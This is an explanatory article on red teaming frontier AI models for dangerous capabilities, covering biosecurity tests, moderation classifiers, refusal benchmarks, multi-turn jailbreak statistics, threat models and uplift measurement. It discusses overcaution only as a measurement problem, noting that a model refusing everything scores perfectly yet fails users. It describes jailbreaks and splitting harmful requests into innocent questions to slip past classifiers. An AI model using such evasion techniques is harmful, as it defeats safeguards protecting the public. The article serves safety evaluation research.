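# Red teaming of frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities

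## What red teaming of AI models is

Red teaming is structured adversarial testing. People or programs try to make a system produce or do something harmful, so that those responsible for it learn what is possible before an attacker does. AI developers do this to their models before release. With the most capable models, they test for rude or biased answers and also for whether the model could help someone, for example, make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, covered both concerns in its definition in *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), where it wrote that red teams should look for "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

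### The model and its safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer was by late 2026, when frontier models included systems such as GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

Developers often train such models in two stages, as OpenAI explained in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). In the first stage, the model learns to predict the next word across a large body of internet text. It picks up grammar, facts, chemistry, programming and much else this way, including dangerous knowledge. The second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, shapes how the model answers. People compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A separate model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and training then pushes the main model towards answers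 that score well. Developers also use this kind of fine-tuning to teach refusal, a model's own decision not to carry out a request.

Refusal training leaves much of the underlying knowledge in place. OpenAI gave the same harmful requests to an early GPT-4 with minimal safeguards and to the version it launched. In the published examples, the early version usually answered, and the launch version usually apologised and declined. But OpenAI claimed only to have reduced the number of working jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests its safeguards should stop.

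Because refusals can fail, developers add other safeguards around the model. Some use classifiers, which are models that label messages and answers as harmful or harmless. Staff also monitor how people use the service and can ban accounts. These system-level safeguards operate outside the model, whereas refusals are trained into it. Someone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can run and retrain, gets the refusals but none of the developer's monitoring.

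A model can act as an agent, pursuing a task over many steps by using tools. In October 2024 Newton Cheng, who ran cybersecurity testing at Anthropic, launched a thousand copies of one agent with instructions to hack into a computer or website and steal data. The targets were simulated. According to Mint, one copy searched source code for a weakness and within minutes reported that it had got in. An agent's scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, a memory and the chance to take repeated steps. A model that fails at a task with a poor scaffold may succeed with a good one.

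A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring, which lets developers compare models. For instance, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored nine percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of scientific work done through a computer's command line. Red teamers, by contrast, can change their approach as they learn. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) valued human testers most where no reliable benchmark existed yet, and described how the testers' findings later become automated tests.

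A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the card for two OpenAI models at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In the card, OpenAI declared that both models had reached its top risk level for cybersecurity, "Critical". It also admitted that it had adjusted their refusals after finding that they resisted jailbreaks less well than before. Developers can be candid in system cards, but they still choose what to include.

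### From war games to GPT-4

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red teaming to US military simulations of the 1960s, in which one side played the Soviet Union, hence "red". Computer security specialists later adopted the idea. A company hires people to attack its network as a real intruder would and report the weaknesses they find, so that it can fix them.

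Chatbots gave developers a reason to borrow red teaming. Microsoft had to withdraw a bot called Tay in 2016 after users provoked it into sending racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Researchers then began paying people to provoke chatbots, and a 2021 collection contained about 5,000 of these conversations. Two papers in 2022 described much larger efforts and established red teaming as a method for large language models.

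*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human attacker with a language model. One model at DeepMind wrote questions, a chatbot built on the company's Gopher model answered them, and a classifier picked out the offensive replies. Half a million questions, written without any examples to copy, produced 18,444 offensive replies, a rate of 3.7%. The Frontier Model Forum later wrote that about 500,000 questions had "elicited offensive responses", but that is the number of questions asked.

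For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022), Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, told them to make an AI assistant behave badly, and collected 38,961 attacks on models of three sizes with different safeguards. After each turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. These choices also provided data for training safer models. Among models trained with human feedback, larger models were harder to attack, as measured by an automated harmfulness score. The workers' own ratings of their success showed no clear trend with model size.

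The gaps in the crowdworkers' testing matter more here. The models had been trained partly on computer code, yet the team found no attacks that asked for malicious programs. When a worker asked for instructions to build a bomb, the worker may not have known enough to judge whether the answer would work. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested bringing in organisations with expertise in the field.

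In August 2022, OpenAI began recruiting outside specialists to test GPT-4 before release, in fields that included chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. OpenAI put the number of experts at more than 50, while the Frontier Model Forum gives 41. They worked in rounds, testing early versions and then versions with more safeguards. On weapons questions, they compared GPT-4 with ordinary search engines and found that it shortened research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to make a weapon, which would also require materials and laboratory equipment that are hard to get. The testers chose the questions themselves, so the hours saved are at best an indication. OpenAI also acknowledged that its testers mostly had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and that its way of finding them probably favoured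 risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

### Anthropic's biology project

Anthropic examined a single field, biological weapons, in more depth. In July 2023 it joined other companies in committing at the White House to test their systems for risks in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. Five days later it published *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), which describes a trial project on this risk. Over six months, Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, who probed its model for information that could help someone design or acquire a biological weapon.

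The work began with threat models, which describe who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and where a model could help. Anthropic and the experts asked which information is dangerous, how a person would have to combine it, and how accurate and dependable the answers would need to be. They gave little weight to a single alarming answer, because someone who wants to do harm usually needs many correct pieces of information in a row. According to the Frontier Model Forum, they also identified the barriers that stop people today and set diagnostic tasks to test whether a model could get someone past them.

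The experts then tested the model. Anthropic taught them to jailbreak it and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools used on its public service. The company used what they learned to build quantitative tests that it could repeat on later models.

The experts found that the model could sometimes produce detailed, accurate knowledge at an expert level, infrequently in most of the areas they studied but more often in some. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to improve them further. It concluded that models without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone and do things they otherwise couldn't. Both effects were probably small in 2023 but growing fairly fast. Anthropic feared that if nobody acted, the risk could become real within two to three years, "rather than five or more".

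The company also reported that simple changes in training made harmful answers less common, and that classifiers made it harder for an attacker to collect the long chain of expert-level answers they would need. It had put both safeguards into its public model by the time it published.

Anthropic considered the details behind the forecast too sensitive to release, so outsiders saw no scores and could not check the reasoning. Anthropic also had not yet measured the central comparison, how much a model speeds up harmful work compared with a search engine, and listed that test among the experiments still to run. The forecast was an informed opinion from people who had spent a long time with the model, and from a company with an interest in the answer.

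Other developers also came to see the danger as serious enough to plan for. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources reports in *Second key update* that twelve companies published safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team observed that every framework released by a frontier developer mentioned biological risk. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes a small study that made the comparison the 2023 project lacked. Novices with access to Anthropic's newest model at the time did somewhat better at planning tasks related to biological weapons than novices without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. This result is consistent with a small effect, but one small study cannot establish how fast the effect was growing.

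### Two questions

By this point, testers were using "red teaming" to mean both testing whether a model follows its rules and testing what someone could do with it if those rules failed.

OpenAI's list of test areas covers both refusals and capabilities. For violence and self-harm, Ahmad and colleagues suggest that red teamers ask whether the model refuses. For the natural sciences, they suggest asking what the model can do and where its abilities change the risk by affecting speed, accuracy, cost or the expertise a person needs.

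How often a model refuses dangerous requests is a poor guide to how much dangerous knowledge it has, and vice versa. A model may answer every forbidden question but get the chemistry wrong, so it constantly breaks its rules without helping anyone. Another may refuse almost perfectly but have knowledge that one new jailbreak would release. The second model is more dangerous, but a test of refusals alone would rank it as safer.

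Scoring whether an attack succeeded is hard. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that obtain the forbidden result, which is meaningful only alongside the number of attempts allowed. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm. They then ran eight common scoring methods on identical answers from two models. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, and two of the methods disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Some of this variation came from errors, such as a classifier that flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. But the rates also differed because some methods checked whether the model had followed instructions, while others checked whether the text could hurt anyone.

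The human benchmark in that study is also limited, because Wan and colleagues counted an answer to a request about weapons or hacking as a success if it gave steps, even steps that would not work. This is reasonable for checking whether a model follows its rules, but a tester who wants to know how dangerous the model is has to find out whether the steps work and whether the person asking could have found them anyway.

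The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a test that OpenAI built around that comparison for a later model. OpenAI randomly assigned biology experts and novices to use the internet, GPT-4o, or a safeguard-free research copy trained not to refuse, while answering questions relevant to creating a biological threat. Comparing the group that used the research copy with the internet group isolates what the model's knowledge adds. Results from the group that used the ordinary GPT-4o are harder to interpret, because a low score could mean that the model lacked the knowledge or that it refused to help.

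Testing a model without its safeguards overstates what an ordinary user could do, because the public never gets that version. Testers mostly accept this, because if the model proves harmless, nobody has to trust the safeguards, and if it proves dangerous, the developer knows how much depends on them.

### The parts of a capability test

A full test for dangerous capabilities has six parts, which build on one another.

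1. The threat model comes first. Testers decide whom they are worried about, what that person would have to do, and at which steps a model might help.
2. They choose the version of the model. An early copy without safeguards can reveal basic risks, but Ahmad and colleagues warn that it may be awkward to use and soon out of date. OpenAI's experts had trouble getting anything useful from the raw GPT-4, before its second stage of training.
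3. Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance the model is capable of on a task, for example with a better scaffold or more practice. Without it, a low score may only show that the testers gave up early.
4. In the domain test, people or agents attempt tasks in biology, hacking or another field. Where possible the testers measure uplift, the increase in what a person can do with the model over what that person can do with other available tools.
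5. For the safeguard test the refusals and classifiers go back on, and testers attack them. They especially want to know whether a universal jailbreak exists, one that works across most harmful requests in a domain.
6. Last comes the decision. The developer compares the results with its capability thresholds, levels of dangerous capability at which it has committed in advance to stronger safeguards. When Anthropic tested an upgraded Claude model in October 2024, its red team had to advise the company's leaders and board whether the model was close to the next threshold. Some of the protections required at that level were not ready, Mint reported, so a model that reached it would have had to wait.

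## How red teaming differs from automated moderation

Automated moderation is software that scores each message or answer against a written policy and then allows, flags or blocks it. Developers use it because people send a released model far more messages than any team of testers could read. Moderation screens actual use, whereas a red team searches for the most harmful output anyone could get from the model.

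### How moderation works

Suppose a user asks about a toxic chemical. Before the main model answers, a classifier checks the question. The classifier is often a smaller, cheaper model that the developer has trained on labelled examples. It returns a score for each category in the policy, such as 0.83 out of 1 for chemical weapons. The score reflects how closely the message resembles the harmful examples, not how dangerous it is, so a chemistry teacher's question can easily score higher than a criminal's carefully worded one.

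The developer then chooses cut-offs. It might allow everything scoring below 0.5, block everything above 0.9 and flag the rest. The user still gets an answer to a flagged request, but a slower model or a human reviewer looks at the exchange later. Some systems also run a classifier on the answer, because an innocent-looking question can draw out a harmful reply. If reviewers see a pattern in an account's flags, they can ban it.

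Harmful messages are rare, so most of what even a very good classifier flags is harmless. If a service receives 10 million messages a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it receives 100 harmful messages a day. A classifier that catches 99% of these and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless messages will flag 99 harmful messages and about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 1 in 100 of the roughly 10,100 flagged messages is therefore harmful. At two minutes per message, reviewers need more than 330 hours to check one day's flags.

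A higher cut-off reduces the number of flags but lets more harmful messages through. Suppose it lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.01% and the catch rate to 90%. Reviewers now get about 1,090 flags a day, of which 90 are real, but the system misses ten harmful messages instead of one. If the system blocks messages without review, each false alarm also denies a customer an answer to a reasonable question. Many of those customers will be virologists and security engineers, whose legitimate work looks most like the harmful examples.

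There is some reason to doubt the 99% figure. Reviewers can count false flags, but not the harmful messages that were never flagged. The developer has to estimate the catch rate from examples it already has, and an attacker with a new method may succeed much more often than those examples suggest. So developers also need people to attack the classifiers on purpose, and some pay outsiders a bounty for getting past them.

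### What moderation misses

When a classifier blocks a request, nobody learns whether the model's answer would have worked. In the example, the model might have given accurate instructions in all 99 blocked cases, or confident but wrong ones, and the moderation log would look the same. To find out, testers have to let the model answer, usually in a version without safeguards, and have someone with the right expertise check the result.

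A classifier that scores one message at a time also has trouble catching a harmful request that someone has split into ordinary questions. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied this with law enforcement and policy experts in scenarios involving romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of a chief executive. Its testers broke requests for help with fraud into innocent-seeming questions and compared the answers with what a web search offered. Splitting the requests got more help out of the models. Even so, the models gave minimal practical assistance with complex crime overall, though open-weight models retrained to remove their safeguards gave substantially more. Splitting a request can therefore get around moderation, but how much this helps an attacker still depends on what the model can do.

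Automated moderation covers only the harms that its policy lists. Somebody has to think of a category, define it and collect examples before a classifier can detect it. This process can miss harms that no single message would reveal. For example, a person who talks to a chatbot companion every day for months may come to depend on it. A red team can investigate a suspected harm like this before anyone has written a rule about it, though testers will also miss harms that don't occur to them.

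### What moderation sees that testers don't

A red team tests a sample of possible attacks, while automated moderation checks every message that passes through it. Anthropic's crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks in 2022, which is a lot for people to write but would be a tiny fraction of a day's traffic on the imaginary service above. Testers also have to guess what criminals will try, and the messages that moderation flags begin to show this only once a model is public. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse alongside testing for harmful outputs.

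Some messages bypass automated moderation entirely. In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had been off for about 50,000 contractors, who generated around 133 million exchanges with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a setting meant for internal use had disabled both blocking and logging, so reviewers never received the suspicious messages. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, many of them without adequate screening. Anthropic later had to use another model to search the contractors' messages for misuse. A red team that tested the public service during this time could have found the classifiers working properly.

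### Refusal tests

A refusal test is a benchmark in which the tester sends a model a fixed set of harmful requests and counts how many the model declines. It is neither moderation nor red teaming in the sense used here. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as opposed to its specific capabilities, and refusal tests fit this definition. One of Anthropic's system cards also puts single-prompt and multi-turn tests of harmful requests in a different chapter from tests of life science and other capabilities.

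The table shows what can happen when someone asks a model for dangerous help.

| | The model refuses | The model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **It is capable of the task** | The user gets nothing, but a jailbreak would release a working answer. | The user gets a working answer. |
| **It is not capable of the task** | The user gets nothing, and a jailbreak would release an answer that fails. | The user gets an answer that breaks the rules and fails. |

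A refusal rate is the share of requests that a model refuses. It doesn't measure what the model could do if it didn't refuse. Two models that each refuse 98 out of 100 requests get the same score, even if one would give 80 working answers without its refusals and the other only three.

Scoring methods can also obscure the difference between a model that refuses to help and one that is unable to. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), a study of training methods, the AI judge for several benchmarks decides whether an answer complies with a harmful request. It is instructed to answer "no" if the model refuses, changes the subject or stays too vague, so refusal and inability may get the same mark. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) reports explicit refusals separately, and notes that an answer without a refusal may still not count as harmful because it is incomplete or technically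 unsuccessful.

A model's refusal rate can also change with the language or wording of a request, even though the model stays the same. *AfriGuard* (2026) found that models seldom refused unsafe prompts in most of the African languages it tested, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions, and that they refused the same prompts more often in English translation. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models and found that attacks succeeded 3.84% of the time with plainly worded harmful requests and 55.14% of the time with reworded requests that had the same aims.

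A model can also get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a public safety ranking on 1 December, therefore combines the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, and gives refusals more weight. The ranking deliberately covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right answer depends more on judgement or context.

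The testers reach proprietary models through the developers' own services but run open-weight models locally, without safety classifiers. This reasonably approximates the conditions a motivated attacker would face. However, a proprietary model's score may include blocks by its developer's classifiers, so it is a poor measure of the model's own refusals.

Scale AI's *Fortress* contains more than 1,010 adversarial prompts, written by experts, about weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless counterpart. A model gets one score for risky answers and another for refusing the harmless prompts, and it can do badly on both. Scale AI designed the benchmark to test a model's safeguards, and distinguishes it from tests of dual-use knowledge, meaning knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses.

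### From one prompt to a conversation

Most refusal tests send one prompt and score one reply, but someone who wants a forbidden answer can rephrase the request or build up to it over several messages. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) measured the difference for Cisco, a networking and security company, on 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single prompts (30,090 in total). The models also faced 6,986 attacks across 1,456 longer conversations, in which the attacker could adapt to the replies. The table gives the attack success rates for some of the models.

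| Model | Single prompts | Multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

GPT-5.4 looked almost as safe as Claude Opus 4.5 on single prompts, but it failed more than twice as often in multi-turn conversations. Changing one setting available to customers halved Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn failure rate. A buyer who chose among these models by their single-prompt scores could pick one that fails more often in conversation.

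Attack success rates for Amazon's three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 percentage points in the longer conversations. This is puzzling because an attacker can ignore extra turns, so the turns alone shouldn't make attacks fail. The fall is probably related to differences between the two sets of attacks or to how Cisco counted. The same factors could explain part of GPT-5.4's ninefold increase, which makes the rises harder to interpret too.

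How successes are counted matters because Cisco's multi-turn rate is a share of attacks, and a conversation contained 4.8 attacks on average. If four attempts fail and a fifth succeeds, the rate for that conversation is 20%, even though the attacker eventually succeeded. If conversations were of similar length, GPT-5.4's 24.68% could mean that attackers succeeded at least once in about a quarter of conversations or in nearly all of them, depending on how the successes were spread across conversations.

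Conley and Chang acknowledge other limits. They tested the models without the content filters and instructions that a finished product would have. Cisco's researchers chose many of the prompts because they were known to work, so the rates don't estimate how often real users succeed. Conley and Chang also did not recheck the existing labels of success and failure. Some results for individual topics rest on five attacks per model, far too few to compare models.

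Cisco has a commercial interest in the result because it sells AI security under the name AI Defense. The study promotes Cisco's system for classifying attacks and its public leaderboard, and suggests that buyers ask for multi-turn results or commission independent tests. Amy Chang told Help Net Security that protective layers around a model "attenuate risk but do not eliminate it". That is a reasonable view, but the study tested neither those layers nor dangerous capability. Among single prompts, the types of content with the highest success rates were hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, and getting a model to swear doesn't show that it could help someone make a weapon.

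In *Building strong safety evaluations*, published on 13 November 2026, Anthropic made a broader case against single prompts and refusal rates. Its engineering team pointed out that developers who call a model safer than its predecessor mean that it scored better on tests someone built. A model that refuses every question about suicide and self-harm would do well on a refusal test but leave a person in crisis without help. Ryan quotes the company's view in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that in such a case "simply declining to engage is, itself, a failure". For biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate requests but withhold the operational details that would enable harm. A tester who counts only refusals would mark that kind of answer as a failure.

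Anthropic gives a romance scam as an example of a harm that builds up over a conversation. As Business Standard describes it, the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question sounds harmless, and only the whole conversation suggests that the user is looking for vulnerable people to exploit. A fixed script tests this poorly because the next question should depend on the last answer. Anthropic therefore has one AI model play the user and respond to the model under test, so repeated runs can take different directions. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point, so a conversation in which only the fifth attack works counts as a failure, which is closer to how an attacker would see it.

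For tests of user wellbeing, Anthropic has also suggested using at least 1,000 distinct items when the tests are simple and single-prompt, and at least 100 when they are complex and multi-turn. By that rough standard, Cisco had plenty of single prompts but slightly too few multi-turn conversations, about 97 per model, and its headline result came from those conversations.

### How each improves the other

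When a red teamer gets a harmful message past a classifier, the developer can label the message, write variations of it and retrain the classifier on them. The developer then has to test the new version on harmless messages, because the retraining may also have made it block more of them, such as questions about chemistry homework. Other companies can use the same examples. One red-teaming dataset that Anthropic released had hundreds of thousands of downloads as other developers tried to make their models safer, according to Anthropic's *Red teaming and model evaluations*. Moderation also helps red teamers, who can imitate real misuse found among the flagged messages instead of guessing what it looks like.

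Automated red teaming can produce far more answers than people can read, so researchers need software to decide which attacks succeeded. They can use moderation models for this, because these models recognise harmful text. DeepMind's researchers used a classifier of this kind in 2022 to pick out Gopher's offensive replies. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) used LLaMA-Guard, a moderation model, to score answers on two benchmarks that had no classifier of their own.

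Any answer that an AI judge mislabels is also miscounted in the attack success rate. Anthropic warns that AI judges can overlook harmful information and favour long answers or those from their own developer's models. A judge may also rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even if the dangerous part follows. Using the same classifier, or a closely related one, both to guard a model and to judge attacks on it is particularly risky. An attack that the guard misses is likely to get past the judge too, and the test will then record a successful attack as a safe answer.

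Using several judges with different training makes this less likely. Galisai and colleagues had three general-purpose models vote on each answer and sent it to human reviewers when the models were unsure or disagreed. If all three models confidently make the same mistake, no person reviews the answer.

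## Threat models and uplift

Human and AI judges need to know who an attacker is and what that person can already do before they can tell whether an answer would help. Testers specify this in the threat model, which must name the actor, the goal, the steps, the hardest step and the tools the actor already has. "Could this model help with a cyberattack?" is too vague to test because any model that writes code could help a little.

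Suppose testers choose a threat model in which one person with a computer science degree, six weeks and $5,000 wants to steal records from a company with up-to-date software. This person has to get into the network, reach the machine that holds the records and copy them out unnoticed. The testers believe most such people would fail to reach the right machine, even with a search engine and free security tools. To test whether the model helps, they can build a replica of the network, recruit people with that background, give half of them the model and compare how many in each group reach the records.

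*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a similar threat model from Meta as an example. Meta starts with an outcome it wants to prevent, a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. It then describes a scenario, such as an attacker who holds the company to ransom and spends much less than the attack would cost on the black market. Finally, it names a capability the model would need, the ability to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. Testers can measure that capability directly, but Meta still has to assume that a model that solves prepared challenges could also break into a real company.

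Developers also use threat models to decide which dangers to test for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five conditions for the risks it tracks most closely. There must be a plausible path from the model to the harm, and the capability must be measurable. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

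### Who the attacker is

A novice may not know which questions to ask, so a model could help by explaining the basics and catching mistakes. A trained individual, such as someone with a doctorate in the field, already knows much of this, so testers look at whether the model saves time or fills gaps outside that person's speciality. A well-resourced group can hire specialists and buy equipment, so it probably gains less from a model than a novice does. But it could do the most damage, so even a small gain may matter.

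Labels like these still leave much about the attacker unspecified. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic, a small AI company, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

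Zhang suggests that testers state six things about the attacker before they begin: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These affect the design of the test. For example, a tester has to decide whether to count a task as solved if the model succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred. The looser rule makes sense for an attacker who can make a hundred attempts and tell which one worked.

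### A chain of four steps

Breaking a plan into steps helps testers see where a model's help would matter most. Imagine an abstract plan with four steps, at which an actor has success chances of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the plan is

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200.

Now suppose a model adds 0.4 to the chance of success at just one step.

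| Step the model helps with | Chance of completing the plan | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | – |
| First, from 0.5 to 0.9 | 0.009 | 1.8 times |
| Second, from 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.015 | 3 times |
| Fourth, from 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.025 | 5 times |

Testers look for the hardest step because the same amount of help makes more difference there. If nobody could complete one of the steps, help with the others would achieve nothing. OpenAI applied this reasoning to GPT-4, treating obtaining materials and equipment as the hard step.

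That reasoning is weaker when the hardest step is merely difficult. If a model made the first three steps certain and gave no help with the fourth, the chance of completing the plan would be 0.1, which is still low but twenty times the original chance. A model can also help a little with every step. If it multiplied all four chances by 1.5, the chance of completing the plan would rise about fivefold, though a tester who looked at only one step might call the improvement modest.

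The steps of a real attack are seldom independent, because people differ in skill and someone who completes one step is more likely than average to complete the next. Suppose half of all attackers succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, and the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives an estimate that 25% of attackers complete both steps. The correct figure is 41%, and nearly all of those attackers are from the skilled half.

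Multiplying the success probabilities of each step can overstate the chance of overall success, because an unnoticed flaw in the first step may ruin the third. Testers who start people on the third step with sound materials will miss this. Attackers can also retry a step, which raises their chance of success. Ten independent attempts at a step with a 0.1 chance give a 65% chance of at least one success, though attackers may run out of money or draw police attention before making that many. Testers can therefore use the chain to decide where to look, but they shouldn't treat the product as a forecast. Having the same people attempt several steps in a row gives better evidence.

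### Hosted and open-weight models

An attacker using a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, must also get past the safeguards without being banned. If the chance of doing that is 0.2, the 0.005 in the example falls to 0.001. With an open-weight model, the chance of getting past the safeguards is close to 1 because the attacker can retrain the model.

Zhang points out that the developer of a hosted model can also respond after release by updating filters, withdrawing access or shutting the model down, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. The threat model for an open-weight release therefore has to include attackers who keep working on the model for years, using scaffolds that don't exist yet. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published little about the attackers they had in mind.

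### The uplift ratio

A threat model identifies where help would matter, and testers then have to measure how much help the model gives. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, complain that red teams usually stop as soon as harmful text appears, without finding out whether anyone could use it. They also found that red teams rarely compare the result with what people could do using a search engine. They propose the ratio

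U = performance of humans with AI / performance of humans alone.

People working without the model still have search engines, documents and ordinary software. A ratio of 1 means the model made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it.

Vaccaro and colleagues want every study to measure at least three conditions: humans alone, the AI alone, and humans with the AI. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contributed anything. Suppose people alone score 20 points, the AI alone scores 60, and people with the AI score 50. U is 2.5 (50/20), but the participants would have done better by submitting the model's own work. The researchers therefore suggest a second ratio, the joint score divided by the better of the two separate scores, which here is 50/60, or 0.83. Seeing that figure, a tester would suspect that U could rise once people had learned to use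 the model properly.

If nobody can do the task without AI, the denominator of U is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given people an entirely new ability, which calls for the closest scrutiny. However, a small study can find no unaided successes by chance. If 5% of novices could do a task unaided, a group of 25 novices would have no successes 28% of the time. A single success in the AI group would then make U infinite.

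The researchers consider missing a dangerous model worse than raising a false alarm. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, such as U = 5. If the model has no effect, the chance of a false alarm should be 5%. They also warn against treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. A claim of safety would require showing that the effect lies within limits set in advance.

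Most earlier studies were too small to meet the suggested standard. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine such studies. Four gave no sample size, and none of the other five had more than 62 people in one condition. The standard itself may be too lenient for the worst weapons, because a study designed to detect a fivefold increase could easily miss a doubling.

### Same ratio, different danger

A model that raises the success rate from 1% to 5% has a U of 5, and so does one that raises it from 10% to 50%. If 1,000 people tried, there would be 40 extra successes with the first model and 400 with the second. By a standard approximation, researchers would need about 470 people in each group to detect the first increase with the proposed power, but only about 30 to detect the second.

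The ratio also has a ceiling when it compares success rates. People who already succeed half the time can at most double their success rate, so U for skilled attackers may look small even when the model makes them almost certain to succeed.

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that U allows comparisons across tasks because it has no units. Such comparisons work less well when the scores are points on a marking scheme. Suppose people's plans score 10 points without the model and 20 with it, so U is 2. If the examiners add 20 points that everyone gets, the scores become 30 and 40, and U falls to 1.33 although nobody's ability has changed. Both plans might also be useless if a working one needs 80 points. Vaccaro and colleagues ask developers to publish the underlying scores and their margins of error alongside the ratio, which would let readers notice such problems.

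### What to compare the model with

Uplift depends on which tools the people without the model can use. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI, but when Google decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it also considers what other public models can do.

Suppose 5% of people succeed with a search engine, 15% with an existing open-weight model and 20% with a new model. The new model has a U of 4 against the search engine, which shows how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. It has a U of 1.33 against the existing model, which shows what this release would add. Both comparisons are useful, but a developer that looks only at the second can call each release a small step while the total danger keeps growing.

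Testers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they need safer stand-in tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose describing tasks by features such as the expertise and time they require, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar ones. But nobody can run the dangerous task to see whether the prediction holds there. Their standard for a good stand-in is unclear. They ask in the main text that it explain more than 25% of the variation in results, but in the appendix they accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%.

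Studies with people can take months, so to keep up with new models they also propose that developers use a statistical model to estimate U from benchmark scores and run human trials when the estimate looks worrying. This is sensible in principle, but the studies they list contain only nine values of U, from several different tasks, which is far too few to calibrate such a model.

### The thresholds

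Developers use capability thresholds to define how much help from a model would be too much. The table describes the main thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks in plain language.

| Threshold | Whom the model helps | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI High, biology and chemistry | Anyone with basic relevant technical training | Making a known biological or chemical threat, with meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021 |
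| OpenAI Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or no human at all | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| OpenAI High, cybersecurity | Not specified | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automating the discovery and use of important flaws |
| OpenAI Critical, cybersecurity | Possibly no human beyond the one who sets the goal | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or planning and carrying out new kinds of attack |
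| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | Producing known chemical or biological weapons |
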